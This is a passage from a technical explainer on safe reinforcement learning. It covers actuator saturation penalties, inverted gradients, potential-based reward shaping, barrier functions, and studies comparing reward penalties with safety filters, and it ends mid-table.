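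PPO draws each action from a normal distribution around a mean $\mu$. If actions at the limit earn high rewards, the updates push the mean up to the limit and beyond. Suppose the limit is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.2. Half of the samples fall below the limit when the mean is 1, but only about one in 740 does when the mean is 1.6, so the agent has almost stopped exploring. Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021) call this "action windup" in *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*. The name comes from feedback control, where a controller that adds up past errors can keep adding them while its actuator is at its limit, and then takes a long time to recover.

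Their remedy is an extra term in the actor's loss:

$$c\,\sum_j \max\big(|\mu_j| - 0.9,\; 0\big)^2$$

The index $j$ runs over the components of the action. The program doubles the weight $c$ when the average of the sum exceeds 0.015 and halves it when the average falls below about 0.007. A single mean at the limit contributes 0.01, so the term allows actions at the limit but discourages larger ones.

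They tested it on a simulated space shuttle that had to glide as far north as possible, stay below a heating limit and arrive at a given height, speed and angle. The two versions below differ only in the loss term. The latitude is for the standard starting state, and the other results are for 1,000 random starting states.

| Version | Latitude reached | Average return | Missed arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
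| With the loss term | 29.96° | 34.67 | 0 |
| Without it | 24.72° | 28.65 | 7 |

Without the term, the mean drifted past the limit in several parts of the flight and never returned. The comparison appears to use only one training run per version, so chance may explain some of the difference.

### Penalising the raw output

The shuttle's loss term works because it depends on the policy's output before clipping. A penalty computed from the executed action can't distinguish two clipped commands, which is another case of action aliasing:

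| Policy's command | Executed command | Square of executed command | Square of clipped excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A constant penalty for every step at the limit is also the same for raw outputs of 1.5 and 3. Only a penalty on the clipped excess makes 1.5 better than 3, which gives an exact critic a slope between them. With tanh, raw outputs of 3 and 5 produce executed commands whose squares differ by only 1%.

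For a squashed actor, the effect of a penalty also depends on where it is added. If the critic takes the squashed command as its input, a penalty in the reward affects the raw output $z$ only through the slope of tanh. At $z = 5$, the critic's slope would have to be about 5,500 times as steep as the gradient the actor needs, so a reward penalty alone may fail to bring the actor out of saturation. A penalty on $z$ in the actor's loss avoids this problem. The gradient of $\max(|z|-2,\,0)^2$ is 6 at $z = 5$, and with a step size of 0.1 this penalty brings $z$ below 2.3 in 11 updates. Alternatively, the designer can treat tanh as part of the environment and give the critic the raw output as its input, so that the actor can follow the gradient of a reward penalty on the raw output.

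Li and van Kampen also add a term to the actor's loss, but theirs penalises changes in the command instead of its size:

$$\lambda\,\Big(\tfrac{1}{8}\,\lvert u_k - \hat u_{k+1}\rvert^4 - \varepsilon\Big)$$

Here $u_k$ is the current command and $\hat u_{k+1}$ is the command the actor would give in the predicted next state. The threshold $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a 0.01-degree change in the deflection. The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises while changes exceed the threshold, as in the Lagrangian method. After training, the first actor's raw outputs stayed within ±0.6, where the slope of tanh was at least 0.6, and the second actor's stayed within ±0.4, where the slope was at least 0.85.

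This term prevents saturation but could do little to reverse it, because its gradient includes the slope of tanh, which is close to zero when the output is saturated. It worked in networks whose outputs started near zero. A policy that stayed at one extreme would also avoid the penalty for changing its command, since the command would stay constant.

The results depended heavily on how fast the second actor's weight grew. Li and van Kampen tested the trained controllers with the vehicle's aerodynamics altered by up to 30%:

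| Growth rate of the weight | Average tracking error |
|---|---|
| 0.0044 | 0.147° |
| 0.00448 | 0.277° |
| 0.0045 | 0.047° |

At the middle rate, brief jumps in the command kept raising the weight after the initial learning phase, and the controller became sluggish. At the lowest rate, the commands still switched rapidly. Adding a low-pass filter to the pitch-rate command during training smoothed the commands and reduced the error from 0.147 to 0.077 degrees.

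### Inverting the gradient

A designer can also leave the reward and the loss unchanged and modify the critic's gradient before it reaches the actor. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) developed this method for simulated soccer in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space*. Their DDPG agent chose an action, such as dashing or kicking, and set its power (from 0 to 100) and direction. Without any bounds, these settings left their permitted ranges within a few hundred updates and kept growing, because the critic's gradient continued to push them higher.

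Let $g$ be the critic's gradient for a setting $p$ with limits $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$. Inverting gradients replaces it with

$$g' = g \times \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_{\max}-p}{p_{\max}-p_{\min}} & \text{if } g \text{ would increase } p \\[2ex] \dfrac{p-p_{\min}}{p_{\max}-p_{\min}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the power of a dash, gradients of +2 and −2 become:

| Power | Instead of +2 | Instead of −2 |
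|---|---|---|
| 50 | +1 | −1 |
| 90 | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| 100 | 0 | −2 |
| 120 | −0.4 | −2.4 |

The upward push disappears at the limit and reverses beyond it. The downward push keeps its full size at the limit, where tanh would suppress it.

Hausknecht and Stone compared this method with tanh and with setting the gradient to zero at the limits, training two agents for each. Both agents with inverted gradients learned to score, as did five more that they trained later. None of the four agents trained with the other two methods could reliably reach the ball. The tanh agents saturated quickly and then repeated the same action with the same extreme settings at every step. They did not recover, even though training used Adam, an optimiser that rescales small gradients. With zeroed gradients, the power still rose as high as 120, possibly because updates for other settings changed shared weights.

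Two agents per method is a small sample. Tanh has remained common, and the underwater study uses it for all five of its learning algorithms. Inverting gradients also requires a critic that is differentiable with respect to the action, so it does not fit PPO. It lets the actor keep learning but does not hold any actuator capacity in reserve. For example, the soccer agents dashed with a power of up to 98.8.

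### Saturation penalties in the reward

A reward penalty can teach the agent to avoid situations that require full power. Suppose the drone flies towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at up to 4 metres per second squared. If it starts braking half a metre from the wall, it needs all of its braking power. If it starts a metre away, it needs only half and can use the rest to counter a gust. The critic can carry a penalty for full braking back to the earlier decision to keep flying fast. A penalty term in the actor's loss affects only the current command, so it weakens the braking in the last half metre, when the drone needs full power.

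A large per-step penalty for full braking, like other per-step penalties, can make crashing the better choice for the agent. At 100 decisions a second, the emergency stop takes 50 steps, so a penalty of 0.1 for each step at full braking adds up to 5, which may be more than the agent loses by crashing.

Many rewards instead include an effort penalty, which grows with the size of the executed command even far from the limit. You et al. subtract the squared action multiplied by 0.1 for a hopping robot, 0.01 for a walking robot and 0.002 for a humanoid. The underwater vehicle's reward penalizes thruster effort with a weight of 1. Both studies compare learning algorithms under the same reward, so they do not isolate the effect of the penalty.

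An effort penalty can be too weak to prevent saturation, as it was for the second actor in Li and van Kampen's baseline. The penalty was the squared deflection multiplied by 0.00001, so a full deflection of 20 degrees added 0.004 per step to the actor's cost, no more than a pitch-rate error of 0.06 degrees per second would add. A penalty can also be too strong, like the fixed torque penalty that left RCPO's half-cheetah without any reward. That example is indirect, because the penalty applied to torque in general and not just at the limit.

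### When full power is the best choice

Penalising full power can reduce performance because some tasks require it. The fastest way to move a vehicle from rest to rest over a distance $d$, with acceleration and braking of at most $b$ and no friction, is to accelerate fully for half the distance and brake fully for the other half. This takes $2\sqrt{d/b}$, or 1 second for 1 metre at 4 metres per second squared. With half the power it takes 1.41 seconds. Keeping 10% of the power in reserve makes the trip only 5% longer than at full power.

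A penalty on the clipped excess alone avoids this objection. As with correction penalties, the policy can command 1 instead of 3 and lose no task reward. But such a penalty doesn't keep any actuator capacity in reserve, because the actuator can stay at its limit without being penalized. Keeping the raw output of a tanh actor below 2 is a compromise. It limits the command to 96.4% of full power, which makes the example trip take about 2% longer, and keeps the slope of the tanh at 0.07 or more.

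How much keeping a reserve reduces performance depends on the task. The soccer agents used nearly full power even though their reward gave them little incentive to score quickly. In the flight-control study, the smoother controllers used no more than 6 of the 20 available degrees after training, and they followed the reference more closely than the saturated baseline.

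## Task knowledge added to the reward

Penalties for saturation or broken constraints discourage some behavior. Designers also guide the agent by adding reward terms based on what they know about the task, such as the direction of the goal, the position of a hazard or the right order of steps.

### A term that cancels out

Potential-based shaping adds $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each step, where the potential $\Phi$ is higher in better states. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged. Over $N$ steps, the discounted terms add up to

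$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches and the next step subtracts the same amount. If the task never ends, the discount factor is below 1 and the potential is bounded, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent has no influence on its starting state, so the term shifts the returns of all policies by the same amount and their ranking stays as it was.

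Ng and colleagues also proved that a designer who knows nothing about the task's rewards and transitions can be sure of preserving the best policy only if the added term has this form. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result and characterises every change to a reward that preserves optimal policies.

### A warning on the ledge

In the ledge example without a penalty, the ledge route is worth 9 and the detour 8.1. Suppose the designer knows the ledge is dangerous and gives it a potential of −5, with 0 for every other state. Stepping onto the ledge now reduces the agent's reward by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Leaving it adds 5, which is worth 4.5 when discounted to the start. The two cancel, so the ledge route is still worth 9 and the agent still takes it, as it would with a potential of −500.

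A potential-based term therefore cannot make an unsafe optimal policy safe. But once a penalty of more than 5 has made the detour the best route, the term can help the agent find the detour sooner.

Suppose the designer adds a penalty of 10 after the critic has learned the task, and gives the ledge a potential of −2, which is the expected penalty there. The first full sweep of backups values the ledge route at −1.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 7.2. This is the correct value, which the critic otherwise reaches only in the second sweep. If each sweep closes a tenth of the gap and the agent makes one trip per sweep, the potential has this effect:

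| Potential of the ledge | Trips before the agent switches | Average violations on those trips |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 17 | 3.4 |
| +2 | 25 | 5 |

In the last row, the designer wrongly assumes that the ledge is a good place to be. The agent still learns to take the detour, but it breaks the constraint more often while learning.

### What changes for the critic and the actor

For any policy, the term lowers both kinds of value by the potential of the current state, as Klassen (2016) notes in lecture slides on the work of Ng and colleagues:

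$$\tilde Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad \tilde V^\pi(s) = V^\pi(s) - \Phi(s)$$

The potential $\Phi$ cancels when the agent subtracts the state value from the action value, so the advantage doesn't change. The critic's slope with respect to the action doesn't change either, because $\Phi$ depends only on the state. With exact values, an actor that uses either the advantage or the slope therefore receives the same update as without shaping.

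Shaping can speed up learning only by making the critic's problem easier. The ideal potential for each state is the best value achievable from it. With this potential, every state has a shaped value of zero, and only mistaken actions have negative values. Knowing it exactly would require solving the task first, but a rough estimate can help. In a grid world where moves succeed about 80% of the time and each step gives a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues estimated it as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

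Q-learning stores the value of each state and action in a table and has no separate actor. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a Q-learner that starts from the values $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives the shaping term makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts from $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$, provided both have the same experiences. The two also behave identically if they choose actions by the differences between values, as they do under most exploration rules. On the ledge, a potential of −2 has the same effect as lowering the table's estimate for the ledge from 10 to 8.

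A designer cannot easily set a neural network's initial value estimates, so the potential is a practical way to supply them. Wiewiora adds that the potential can be any function of the state, which may help a learner that can represent the state only coarsely.

For PPO and A2C, the term enters the critic's surprise, which becomes

$$r + \gamma\big(V(s') + \Phi(s')\big) - \big(V(s) + \Phi(s)\big)$$

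This is the temporal-difference error of a critic that estimates $V + \Phi$ under the original reward. With the outdated critic and $\lambda = 0$, choosing the ledge at the start had an advantage of 0. A potential of −2 immediately lowers this to −1.8, which is below the detour's advantage of −0.9. With $\lambda = 1$, the potential changes only the baseline, so it affects only the noise in the estimates.

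Starting values also affect exploration. Wiewiora points out that a learner whose starting values are too low may take exponentially long to find a goal, while optimistic values avoid this in deterministic tasks. But an agent with optimistic values tries every untried action, including dangerous ones. The designer can assign a low potential to known hazards so that the starting values are pessimistic there and optimistic elsewhere.

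### When an episode ends early

If the episode stops after $N$ steps, the proof leaves a remainder, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, which depends on the agent's final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second is better, but the shaped rewards for entering them are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the first for any discount factor above about 0.1.

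The same mistake can reward a crash. Suppose the drone's potential rises as it approaches the next waypoint, and the drone hits a wall where the potential is 8. If the program uses this potential for the final state, it adds a hidden bonus of 8 for crashing. A potential of −8 near the wall would instead add a hidden penalty, but the designer did not choose its size with safety in mind.

Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, even if it ends only because time has run out. The state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. The drone then loses 8 on the step that ends in the crash, which cancels the earlier gains.

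With a negative potential near the wall, however, the correct shaping term gives the drone a reward of 8 on the step when it crashes. Over the whole flight, this reward only offsets what the drone lost on its approach, but a critic that has not yet learned about the rest of the flight may count it as a net gain.

### A constant that should not matter

Adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state does not change the best policy, but Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that it can determine whether the agent learns at all. They add $b/(\gamma-1)$ to the potential, which raises the reward of every step except the last by $b$. With a discount factor of 0.95 and $b = 1$, the potential of every non-final state falls by 20, and the reward for the last step of an episode rises by 20.

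Early in training, an action becomes more attractive only if its shaped reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}}$, where $Q_{\text{init}}$ is the critic's starting value. Müller and Kudenko therefore choose

$$b = (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}} - r$$

where $r$ is the usual reward per step. Steps towards a higher potential then tend to land above the threshold and steps towards a lower one below it.

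The first tests used Q-learning on a grid, with five runs per setting and a potential based on the exact distance to the goal. When the only reward was 1 at the goal, only the recommended constant led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. When every step gave a reward of -1, some runs using the same rule learned very quickly and others did not learn at all. The agent also received the extra last-step reward when an episode hit its limit of 250 steps, so in the failed runs it kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time.

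Two further tests used a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table with a neural network, and ten runs per setting. In the first, a cart had to balance a pole and received a reward of 1 per step until the pole fell or the cart left its track. The potential was higher the closer the pole was to upright. The agents learned faster and better than without shaping when $b$ was zero or below, but consistently failed almost immediately when it was above zero. This is probably because a positive $b$ made failing look like an excellent outcome. At a discount factor of 0.99, $b = 1$ adds 100 to the reward on the step when the pole falls, while the untrained networks mostly predicted values between −1 and 1. In the second test, a car had to build up speed to climb out of a valley and received a reward of −1 per step. Only $b = 0$ and $b = 1$ worked reliably, and the recommended value of 1 worked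 best.

The cart-pole result matters for safety because the best policy was the same in every version, and a guarantee about the best policy does not limit how often the agent fails before finding it.

Müller and Kudenko also describe a flaw that affects any continuous potential. At a discount factor of 0.99, a drone that stays where the potential is −10 earns 0.1 per step, and it still earns about 0.05 on a step that takes it to −10.05. A drone that makes 100 decisions a second moves only slightly per step, so it can collect small positive rewards while approaching a hazard. These rewards cancel out in the long run, but they can mislead an agent that is still learning. An exponentially growing potential reduces the problem.

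Potential-based shaping has rarely been tested on realistic robots. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most studies have used grid worlds or other small systems, and robotics has mainly relied on ordinary shaping terms, which don't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Control engineers describe a safe region with a barrier function $h(s)$, which is positive inside the region, zero at its edge and negative outside. A system that starts inside stays inside if, at every moment,

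$$\dot h + k\,h \ge 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $k$ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, $h$ may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge not at all.

Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, add the left side of this condition to the reward. For a pole that should tilt by no more than $\phi$, they use $h = \phi^2 - \theta^2$, where $\theta$ is the tilt. With $k = 1$, a weight $w$ and a tilting speed of $\omega$, the term is

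$$w\,\big(\phi^2 - \theta^2 - 2\,\theta\,\omega\big)$$

Suppose the limit is 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, and the weight is 10:

| Tilt | Tilting speed | $h$ | $\dot h$ | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.03 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.0039 | −0.057 | −0.53 |

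Falling at 0.15 radians per second does not change the reward when the pole is halfway to the tilt limit, but lowers it by 0.53 just before the limit. A penalty based only on tilt would be the same for a falling pole and a recovering one at the same angle.

The condition must hold at every moment, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so it can accept −0.7 on one step if it gains more on other steps. Nilaksh and colleagues note that their method gives no safety guarantee and does not imply safety during training. They also leave the action out of the condition, so the designer does not need a model of the machine. However, nothing ensures that the cart can push hard enough to meet the condition.

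The barrier term is closely related to a potential. If a step lasts $\Delta t$ and the program evaluates $kh$ in the new state, the term (leaving out the weight) equals

$$\underbrace{\gamma\,\frac{h(s')}{\Delta t} - \frac{h(s)}{\Delta t}}_{\text{potential-based}} \;+\; \Big(k + \frac{1-\gamma}{\Delta t}\Big)\,h(s')$$

The first part cannot change the best policy, but the second part can. The second part is a bonus on every step for being well inside the safe region. At 50 decisions a second, with a discount factor of 0.99 and $k = 1$, this bonus is $1.5\,h$. The designer has to choose the bonus's weight or let the weight change during training, as in the Lagrangian method.

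A Lyapunov function $L(s)$ encodes stability instead. It is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and a controller that keeps lowering it brings the system to the target. Setting $\Phi = -L$ rewards progress towards the target without changing the best policy. Kushwaha and Biron describe how both kinds of function can also shape the critic or the actor's loss, or serve as a filter. They list as an open problem whether a Lyapunov function remains valid when a network only approximates it or when the system reaches states unlike those in training.

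### Barrier terms on walking robots

Nilaksh and colleagues tested their terms with TD3 on a cart-pole task and three simulated running robots, with ten runs for each robot. On the robots, the barrier kept each joint angle within the range in the robot's specification. Besides the quadratic function, they tried an exponential one that is almost flat inside the limits and drops steeply beyond them.

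On the cart-pole task, agents with the quadratic barrier used 59% as much energy to steady the pole as agents without a barrier, and those with the exponential barrier used 79% as much. A humanoid robot trained with the exponential barrier used about 49% as much energy for the same kinetic energy and learned 1.56 times as fast. The quadratic barrier did not noticeably speed up the humanoid's learning.

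They also trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, in simulation with PPO and the exponential barrier. With the barrier, the robot used 78% as much energy as without it and moved more smoothly. On the real robot, a policy trained with the barrier for 2,500 episodes followed commands without falling, while a policy trained without it for 5,000 episodes fell.

These results cover speed, energy and smoothness, but Nilaksh and colleagues do not report how often the joints exceeded their limits, so the effect on the constraint is unknown. Their baseline had no term for joint angles, so a plain penalty near the limits might have worked just as well. They chose the barrier's settings by a grid search, which also favors the barrier.

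### Rules that unfold over time

Some safety rules depend on the order of events. For example, a drone might have to land within five steps of a low-battery warning. Designers can write such a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, and a program can convert it into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states.

For this rule, the automaton waits until the warning occurs and then counts down from five. If the drone lands in time, the automaton returns to waiting. If not, the automaton enters a violation state, where the designer can subtract a penalty. The agent needs to observe the countdown because the same drone state can lead to different rewards depending on the countdown, and the critic could not distinguish these cases without it.

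According to *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, agents trained on rewards from such an automaton learn to maximise the probability of satisfying the rule. This applies to agents rewarded only by the automaton, because a separate task reward could outweigh the automaton's penalty.

The automaton can also supply a potential. Ng and colleagues tested a similar idea on a grid where the agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. Their potential was

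$$\Phi = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\;t$$

where $n$ is the number of flags already collected and $t$ an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. With $t = 50$, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. The same construction could reward progress through a safety procedure that is already worth following.

### Penalties written by a language model

In *RL2*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the penalties for a SAC agent that managed a power network. Every 15 minutes, the agent set the output of generators, solar panels and batteries. Its reward was minus the operating cost. Voltages had to stay within 5% of their nominal value, and no line could carry more than its capacity.

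The language model, a September 2024 version of Qwen-Max, received a description of the network and its limits and wrote two penalty functions in Python. A check confirmed that the code ran and that the penalties grew with the violation. The SAC agent then trained for 500 episodes and controlled the network for one typical day. The language model received the cost, the violations and a verdict of "good" or "bad", then revised its functions for the next cycle.

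The table gives average results over five runs on two standard test networks. The last column is the average share of nodes with voltage outside the limits.

| Network | Penalties | Operating cost | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 nodes | First draft | 15.04 | 8.5% |
| 33 nodes | Intermediate | 14.87 | 4.4% |
| 33 nodes | Final | 15.12 | 0.14% |
| 69 nodes | First draft | 25.73 | 4.5% |
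| 69 nodes | Intermediate | 26.99 | 3.6% |
| 69 nodes | Final | 30.38 | 0.11% |

The first drafts had a sensible form but were too weak. The final version reduced violations by a factor of about 60 on the smaller network and 40 on the larger one, where the cost rose by 18%. An optimisation program with a full model of the network had no violations, and its costs were more than 20% lower than the final agents'.

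The language model did much of the work of an engineer tuning a penalty by hand, and it also needed a full training run to test each revision. The reported results come from the same kind of typical day that guided the revisions, so they may overstate how well the final functions work on unusual days. Yang and colleagues did not compare these functions with penalties written by an expert or with a learned weight.

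### Rewards that agents can collect in a loop

The best-known failure of added rewards involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to balance the bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point and collected the reward on part of every lap.

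Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, followed by a goal with a reward of 100. Any move that doesn't reach the goal has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each move forward, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. The agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, so it can collect more than 100 without ever reaching the goal. A potential that rises by 3 from each position to the next also subtracts 3 for each move back, so going forward and back loses 2, as it did originally.

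A bonus for safety can create the same kind of loop. A drone that earns a reward for moving away from a wall but loses nothing for approaching it can fly towards the wall and retreat again and again. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the general rule that, in tasks without discounting, the added rewards must sum to zero around every cycle of states.

### Missing hazards and wide margins

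The potential in Müller and Kudenko's cart-pole test covered the pole's angle but not the end of the track. The agents could still learn to avoid the end because leaving the track stopped the episode, and they received no further rewards. When a potential leaves out a hazard, the task reward still has to account for it. A penalty or barrier term gives no protection from a hazard it leaves out, and may even push the agent toward it. Nilaksh and colleagues, for example, used barriers only for their robots' joint angles and suggest joint speeds as a next step.

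Too much caution can be just as hard to notice. The Brown University slides describe a bicycle agent that receives a bonus for keeping its balance. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the agent may ride in circles forever, because the balance bonuses add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal.

Barrier terms can have a similar effect. Suppose the drone in the box receives a bonus of $w\,(z-0.5)(1.5-z)$ per step, where $z$ is its height in metres. The bonus is largest in the middle of the box, at 1 metre, while the task reward falls by 1 for each metre from the path. In steady flight, the drone then gains nothing by following a path above

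$$z = 1 + \frac{1}{2w}$$

Where the path leads out through the top of the box, the drone stays inside only if the weight is above 1. But if the weight is above 1.11, the drone also leaves a path at 1.45 metres, which is inside the box. At a weight of 2, it flies at 1.25 metres, 20 centimetres below that path.

An exponential barrier lets the drone fly closer to the limit. With a bonus of $0.1\,(1 - e^{50(z-1.5)} - e^{50(0.5-z)})$, the drone follows the path exactly at 1.45 metres, and where the path leaves the box, it stops about 3 centimetres below the top. However, the reward drops steeply near the limit, and a neural critic tends to smooth out this drop.

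## Reward penalties compared with direct enforcement

Penalties, barrier terms and bonuses all change what an agent learns to prefer. For this to keep a drone within its permitted area, the preference must be strong enough, the agent must learn it, crashes during training must be tolerable, and the learned behavior must still work in new conditions.

### Four gaps between a penalty and a safe drone

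The penalty for a violation may be smaller than the reward gained from it, as when the drone gains 8 by cutting a corner outside the box and loses only 5. *Safe Value Functions* proves that a large enough penalty solves this problem in deterministic tasks, but a designer may not know how large it must be. *MC-CPO* (2026) describes the same problem in a tutoring program that earns reward for keeping students engaged and loses some when learning suffers. If engagement earns enough, neglecting learning can remain the best policy. In the paper's largest experiments, varying the penalties by a factor of 100 made no noticeable difference.

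Training may also fail to reach the best policy. Even if staying inside the box is the best choice under a penalty of 20, a critic that smooths the drop in value at the wall can leave the drone clipping the wall on one bend in fifty. Raising the penalty may not help. Tessler and colleagues point out that an agent receives little reward early in training, so a large penalty can outweigh the task reward. The drone might then learn to hover in the middle of the box and never improve on that.

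An agent trained with a reward penalty may have to break the constraint to learn to avoid doing so. A drone penalized for hitting walls, for example, has to hit them often enough for the penalty to spread back to the decisions that led to the crashes. In a simulator these crashes waste only computing time, but on a real drone each one can break a propeller.

Finally, the trained drone may meet states it never saw in training. A policy trained in still air may respond badly to a strong gust, and the penalty can no longer change the policy because learning is over. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* tested a simulated four-legged robot trained with PPO under randomized conditions. Its success rate collapsed when noise disturbed even a small share of its actions. The robot was trained with an ordinary walking reward, so the test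 does not show whether a safety penalty would have helped.

With constrained optimisation, the designer doesn't have to guess the penalty weight, but the agent still learns by violating constraints, and nothing checks the final policy's actions. A filter or fallback controller can close all four gaps if its model of the machine is correct and a safe action always exists.

### The ball and the spaceship

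In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues compared reward penalties with direct enforcement. They used DDPG on four simulated tasks and ended an episode whenever the agent broke a constraint.

In the two ball tasks, the agent set a ball's velocity to keep it close to a target that jumped to a new place every two seconds. The ball had to stay on a line of length 1 in one task and in a cube with sides of length 1 in the other. The reward was 1 at the target and fell to zero about 0.32 away from it.

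In the two spaceship tasks, the agent controlled thrusters, so the ship kept drifting after the thrust stopped. The ship had to reach a fixed target without touching the walls of a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. The agent received a reward of 1,000 for reaching the target and no other reward.

The safety layer was a filter with a learned model. For each constraint, a small network $g$ predicted how the action $a$ would change a safety signal $c$, such as closeness to a wall, over the next step:

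$$c' \approx c + g(s)\cdot a$$

If the prediction exceeded the limit $C$, the layer made the smallest correction that removed the excess:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = a_{\text{prop}} - \frac{c + g\cdot a_{\text{prop}} - C}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\; g$$

Suppose a drone is at a height of 1.40 metres, its limit is 1.45 metres, and each unit of upward command adds 0.1 metres. A command of 0.8 would take the drone to 1.48 metres, so the layer reduces it to 0.5. The formula applies when at most one constraint requires a correction at a time. Dalal and colleagues also set the limits slightly inside the real boundaries to leave room for inertia.

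For the shaped version, they gave the agent a large negative reward in a strip along the boundaries, −1 in the ball tasks and −1,000 in the spaceship tasks. They tried six strip widths from 0.08 to 0.23, with ten runs each. Many episodes ended in a violation at every width. The best width differed between tasks, and the results showed no clear trend. They then compared the best width for each task with plain DDPG and with the safety layer:

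| Task | Plain DDPG | Best shaping | Safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on a line | Learned reasonably well | Higher return, fewer violations | Highest return, no violations |
| Ball in a cube | Only the best runs learned | Higher return, fewer violations | Highest return, no violations |
| Both spaceship tasks | Did not learn | Highly negative returns | Learned quickly, no violations |

The safety layer prevented every violation in all ten runs of each task. It also sped up learning, because episodes no longer ended at a wall before the agent found the target.

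Dalal and colleagues concluded that shaping did harm in the spaceship tasks, but the returns with and without shaping are hard to compare. The task reward is never negative, so the shaped agents' negative returns must include the shaping penalties. These returns show that the agents kept entering the penalized strip, but not that they reached the target less often than plain DDPG, which also failed.

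The size of the penalty may have contributed. A ship that needs five more steps to leave the strip but could hit the wall in two would lose 5,000 by escaping and only 2,000 by crashing. A smaller penalty might have worked better, but the experiments varied the strip's width and kept the penalty fixed.

The safety layer also had the advantage of a model trained beforehand on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Some of those episodes could have ended in violations, but the count of zero violations covers only the reinforcement learning that followed.

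### Later comparisons

Later studies mostly support the result for constraints that must hold at every step. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) compared penalties of different sizes, three constrained algorithms and a newer safety layer on a stabilisation task. The safety layer learned a reasonable policy and ended training with no violations. The paper describes reward penalties as straightforward but cumbersome for balancing safety against performance.

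Kushwaha and Biron compared published results on pendulums, cart-poles and simple quadrotors. Trained agents with hard filters typically had no violations or almost none, while those trained with shaped rewards had violation rates of 1% to 10%. Filters also reduced the training data needed to reach a given level of safety by 30% to 60%, compared with 10% to 25% for shaping. The studies used different constraints and measures, so these ranges are only a rough guide.

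Some tasks require a more carefully chosen penalty than others. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot using TRPO with fixed penalties. A weight of 1 led to very large constraint violations, while a weight of 5 produced a robot that never learned to earn any reward. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) used a grid world in which the agent's state also included information about the constraint. In that task, weights of 1, 5 and 10 could all work well, but a weight of 0.001 had little more effect than no penalty.

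### Penalised and constrained agents on benchmarks

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) reports that Safety Gym's creators concluded from their first results that constrained learning needed stronger or better-tuned algorithms. On two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, Hazra and colleagues found that two newer constrained algorithms earned more reward than their own but still never found a policy that met the cost limit.

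The broadest recent test is *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs up to 200 times faster than comparable older ones. It has eight tasks, including navigation, walking and reaching, each at three levels of difficulty. *CRAX* compares seven safe learning methods, including PPO with the cost subtracted from the reward and two versions of PPO with a Lagrangian weight, one with PID control and one without. Each method trained for 500 million steps, usually in ten separate runs. No method was best across all tasks, and learning safe behavior from camera images remained largely unsolved.

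In these tests, a policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode stays below 25, so the results provide little evidence about constraints that must never be broken.

Constrained methods also need tuning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), agents choose among ready-made routines instead of single actions. The study tried six penalties for one version and a range of cost limits and learning rates for a Lagrangian version. At one cost limit, raising the learning rate of the Lagrangian weight had this effect:

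| Learning rate of the weight | Average return |
|---|---|
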